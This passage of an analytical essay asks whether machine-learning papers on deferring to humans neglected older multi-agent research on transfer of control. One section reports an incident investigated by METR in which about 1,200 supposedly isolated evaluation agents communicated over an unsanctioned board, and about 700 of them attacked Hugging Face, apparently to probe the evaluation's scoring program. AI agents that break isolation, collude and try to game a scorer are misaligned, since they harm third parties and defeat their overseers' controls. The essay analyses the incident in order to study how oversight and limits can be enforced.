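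The same is true of planning over time. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020), another version of the paper by Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues, starts from an ordinary Markov decision process and notes that a general-purpose learning algorithm could already solve the problem. The paper sounds very much like multi-agent research because it describes a team of agents and a control switch that determines who acts at each step. But any competent modeller who adds a penalty for switching will end up recording who is in control.

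Evidence of borrowing would have to be something that decision theory doesn't require, such as the H(5)A notation or the idea of postponing a meeting, at some loss, to gain extra time. The deferral methods in the four papers use neither. A shared basis in decision theory is therefore a good answer to any suspicion of uncredited use. Failing to search for earlier work is still hard to excuse, since two groups that start from the same theory have more reason to compare results.

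A defender of the machine-learning papers could also reply that predicting a label for one input is a different problem, which is largely true of the retina photographs. Raghu and colleagues have a limited number of doctors' readings to allocate, so if the algorithm handles half of the photographs, each of the others can receive twice as many readings. Human time is scarce here, as it was for people supervising uncrewed aircraft, but a photograph does not change while it waits for a doctor, so modelling the harm done by waiting would have added little.

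The reply works less well for Madras and colleagues. They point out that someone often still has to decide a case after a model declines to answer, which is also the starting point of the 2002 model. One of their examples is a judge in a bail hearing, where the defendant may well be in custody until the judge decides, yet their loss function ignores delay. The reply hardly works for agents built on language models, because a task can stall for hours while an approver is asleep.

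The most practical defence is that the older models were hard to use. Friday's hand-set reward weights, for example, were not safe to copy to another office, and the 2002 paper offered developers no ready-made component. Mirsky and colleagues call knowledge acquisition a well-recognised bottleneck of the older agent designs, and Dignum and Dignum describe traditional agents as controllable but limited, because someone had to add all their intelligence by hand.

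He could still have used its list of what to measure. A designer does not need a hand-tuned planner to ask how long approvers usually take to reply, how each hour of delay affects other people, and what the agent should do if nobody answers. These questions would fit on one page of a design document. Nobody copied the system because Friday's numbers were hard to reuse, but that difficulty does not justify leaving the questions out.

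### Security incidents as evidence of neglect

In their conclusion, Mirsky and colleagues attribute recent security incidents partly to this neglect and partly to the agents' growing abilities. They cite one incident as support, disclosed by Hugging Face on 16 July 2026.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated that incident and published its findings in August 2026. Agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

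A better rule for handing over decisions would probably not have prevented this. Such a rule helps an agent that recognises when a decision belongs to its supervisor and has a way to reach him. An agent that decides by expected utility alone, and puts a high value on understanding the scoring program, might calculate that it should go ahead. The Friday users' prohibitions, which no expected gain could override, are closer to what the situation required. But isolating the agents was already meant to work as a prohibition, and it failed, so the more urgent question is how to enforce a limit from outside the agent.

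The incident fits the argument of Dignum and Dignum better. They warned before the attack that many risks come from agents acting together, and that focusing on single agents leaves gaps in safety and oversight. Because the warning came first, it carries more weight than an explanation offered afterwards. But it is general, and does not identify a method from the older literature that would have kept 1,200 agents from finding a way to communicate.

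To show that neglecting the earlier work caused harm, someone would have to name the older method that was missing and show that it would have changed the outcome. Researchers could test whether it would have done so by rebuilding the evaluation in a sealed simulation and running it many times, with the method switched on in half of the runs. If the method cut the share of runs with a forbidden action from 10% to 4%, about 280 runs with the method and 280 without it would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

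A successful test would not show why the method was missing. The developers may never have heard of it, or they may have considered it and decided that it would slow the work too much. Only the first would be neglect of the literature, and design documents and interviews could show which happened. Comparing companies would also help if those that employ multi-agent researchers had fewer incidents than others with equally capable agents and equally risky tasks.

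The history of Electric Elves is a reason for caution about the result. Its developers were specialists in multi-agent systems, but their first design, in 2000, ignored how serious a mistake would be. Horvitz had published a rule that took this into account in 1999. By the standard that Mirsky and colleagues apply to language-model researchers, the founders of the literature on transfer of control had also neglected earlier work.
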